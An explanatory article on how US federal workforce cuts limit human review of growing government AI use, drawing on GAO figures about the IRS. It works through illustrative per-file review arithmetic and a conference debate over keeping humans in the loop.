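Even well-trained reviewers need time, and agencies now have far fewer employees. Nearly 378,000 people left major federal agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to a GAO summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The net loss was about 251,000. Most agencies shrank by more than 10%, and several by more than 30%. These totals cover every kind of job, so they do not show how many reviewers each agency lost.

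Agencies adopted many more AI systems over a similar period. At 11 agencies, the number of generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 61% of these supported internal work such as writing and tracking programmes, and only 15% concerned government services. Many were also still in development, so reviewers' workload will not have grown ninefold. But VA alone listed 367 AI uses of all kinds by December 2025, up from 40 in 2023, and each high-impact use needs staff who know the system's faults.

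The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, shows how staff cuts can also remove the specialists reviewers depend on. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, compared with ten in August 2022, and was still developing 61% of them. Its uses include choosing which tax returns to audit. One IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. IRS officials planned to use more AI but had not identified the skills they needed or made a plan to fill the gaps.

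Those 63 people were not necessarily reviewers, and the IRS could lose them without losing any auditors. However, auditors might then have nobody to tell them how often a system is wrong. If a program started to select too many returns from people who changed jobs during the year, each auditor would see a few weak cases and might attribute them to chance. A specialist who compared the results of 5,000 audits could find the pattern and warn the auditors.

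GAO also found that the IRS's inventory left out several AI tools that officials said contractors had provided to help build criminal cases. An office responsible for AI training can hardly teach staff to recognise the faults of a tool it doesn't know about. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include identifying the missing skills and planning how to obtain them. GAO listed them all as open and expected an update from the IRS in autumn 2026.

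Planning was uneven elsewhere too. When OPM reviewed 24 agencies, six had included AI in their workforce planning and ten were working on it. The other eight had either not included it or not addressed the question.

### Six minutes for each file

Staffing limits what training can achieve. If 20 reviewers each have six hours a day to check files, and the software sends them 1,200 files a day, they have six minutes for each file. That may be enough to check a two-page résumé against a clear requirement, but a reviewer would have to read nearly three pages a second to get through a 1,000-page disability file in that time.

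If four of the 20 officials leave, each file gets 4.8 minutes. If the agency also uses the software to increase its intake to 1,500 files a day, each gets about 3.8 minutes. The agency could still report that a trained official had reviewed every decision.

Good training can make the shortage more visible. Suppose the original 20 reviewers take a course that teaches them to open the source records, and they now spend eight minutes on each file instead of six. They can finish 900 files a day, which leaves 300 unchecked and creates a backlog of 6,000 after 20 working days. A manager who sees only the backlog might conclude that the course slowed staff down and order them back to six minutes, which would undo whatever the course had achieved.

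If a full independent review takes 30 minutes, the same 20 people can review 240 files a day. The agency would need 100 reviewers to examine all 1,200 files this way. With only 20, it has to choose between checking every file quickly and reviewing only some of them fully.

One option is to concentrate on the decisions that do the most harm when they are wrong. If 200 of the 1,200 outputs propose a denial, reviewers could examine all of those in 6,000 minutes and use the remaining 1,200 minutes to examine a random sample of 40 proposed grants. The other 960 grants would take effect without human review, so the agency would have to acknowledge that they were fully automated and make sure that the law allowed this.

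This would be a better use of staff if a six-minute review catches almost nothing, but a worse one if most errors are obvious enough to spot in two minutes, such as an impossible date. An agency could find out which is the case by timing its reviewers on files with planted errors. These figures are illustrative, and any agency can substitute its own.

### The disagreement over keeping a human in the loop

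Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable", FedScoop reports. He said that after the cuts his department lacked the staff and contract support to do it, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back.

This was one official's view and does not show that USDA has abandoned human review. Rojas works in IT and security, and he did not propose letting software decide who gets farm loans or food assistance. He wanted AI agents to have as few privileges as possible, and would let them run without a person only where an agency managed risk well, had analysed its networks and monitored them continuously.

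Those controls suit some tasks better than others. If an agent that installs security updates can reach only a few computers, a mistake will do limited damage and a technician can probably reverse it. Monitoring can also show that the agent tried to open a file it had no permission to read. But a program can wrongly deny a benefit without exceeding its permissions. Nothing on the network would look unusual, and someone would have to compare the decision with the claimant's file to find the error.

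Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event and favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

Phogat and Rojas could both be right, because they were making different points. Phogat's was about who answers for a mistake, and an agency remains responsible however few staff it has. Rojas's was about resources, and a reviewer still has no more than six minutes, regardless of who is responsible. An agency in this position could use the software for fewer decisions or hire more reviewers. If it fully automates some decisions, it should at least do so openly and not keep an official in the process only to sign.

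Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, told the conference that the government needs people with the expertise to say "that's not right". It would need them even under Rojas's approach, in which agents do the work and report back. Someone would still have to judge whether the report is correct, and that person would need the same knowledge of the law, the records and the system's faults as a reviewer who checks every case.
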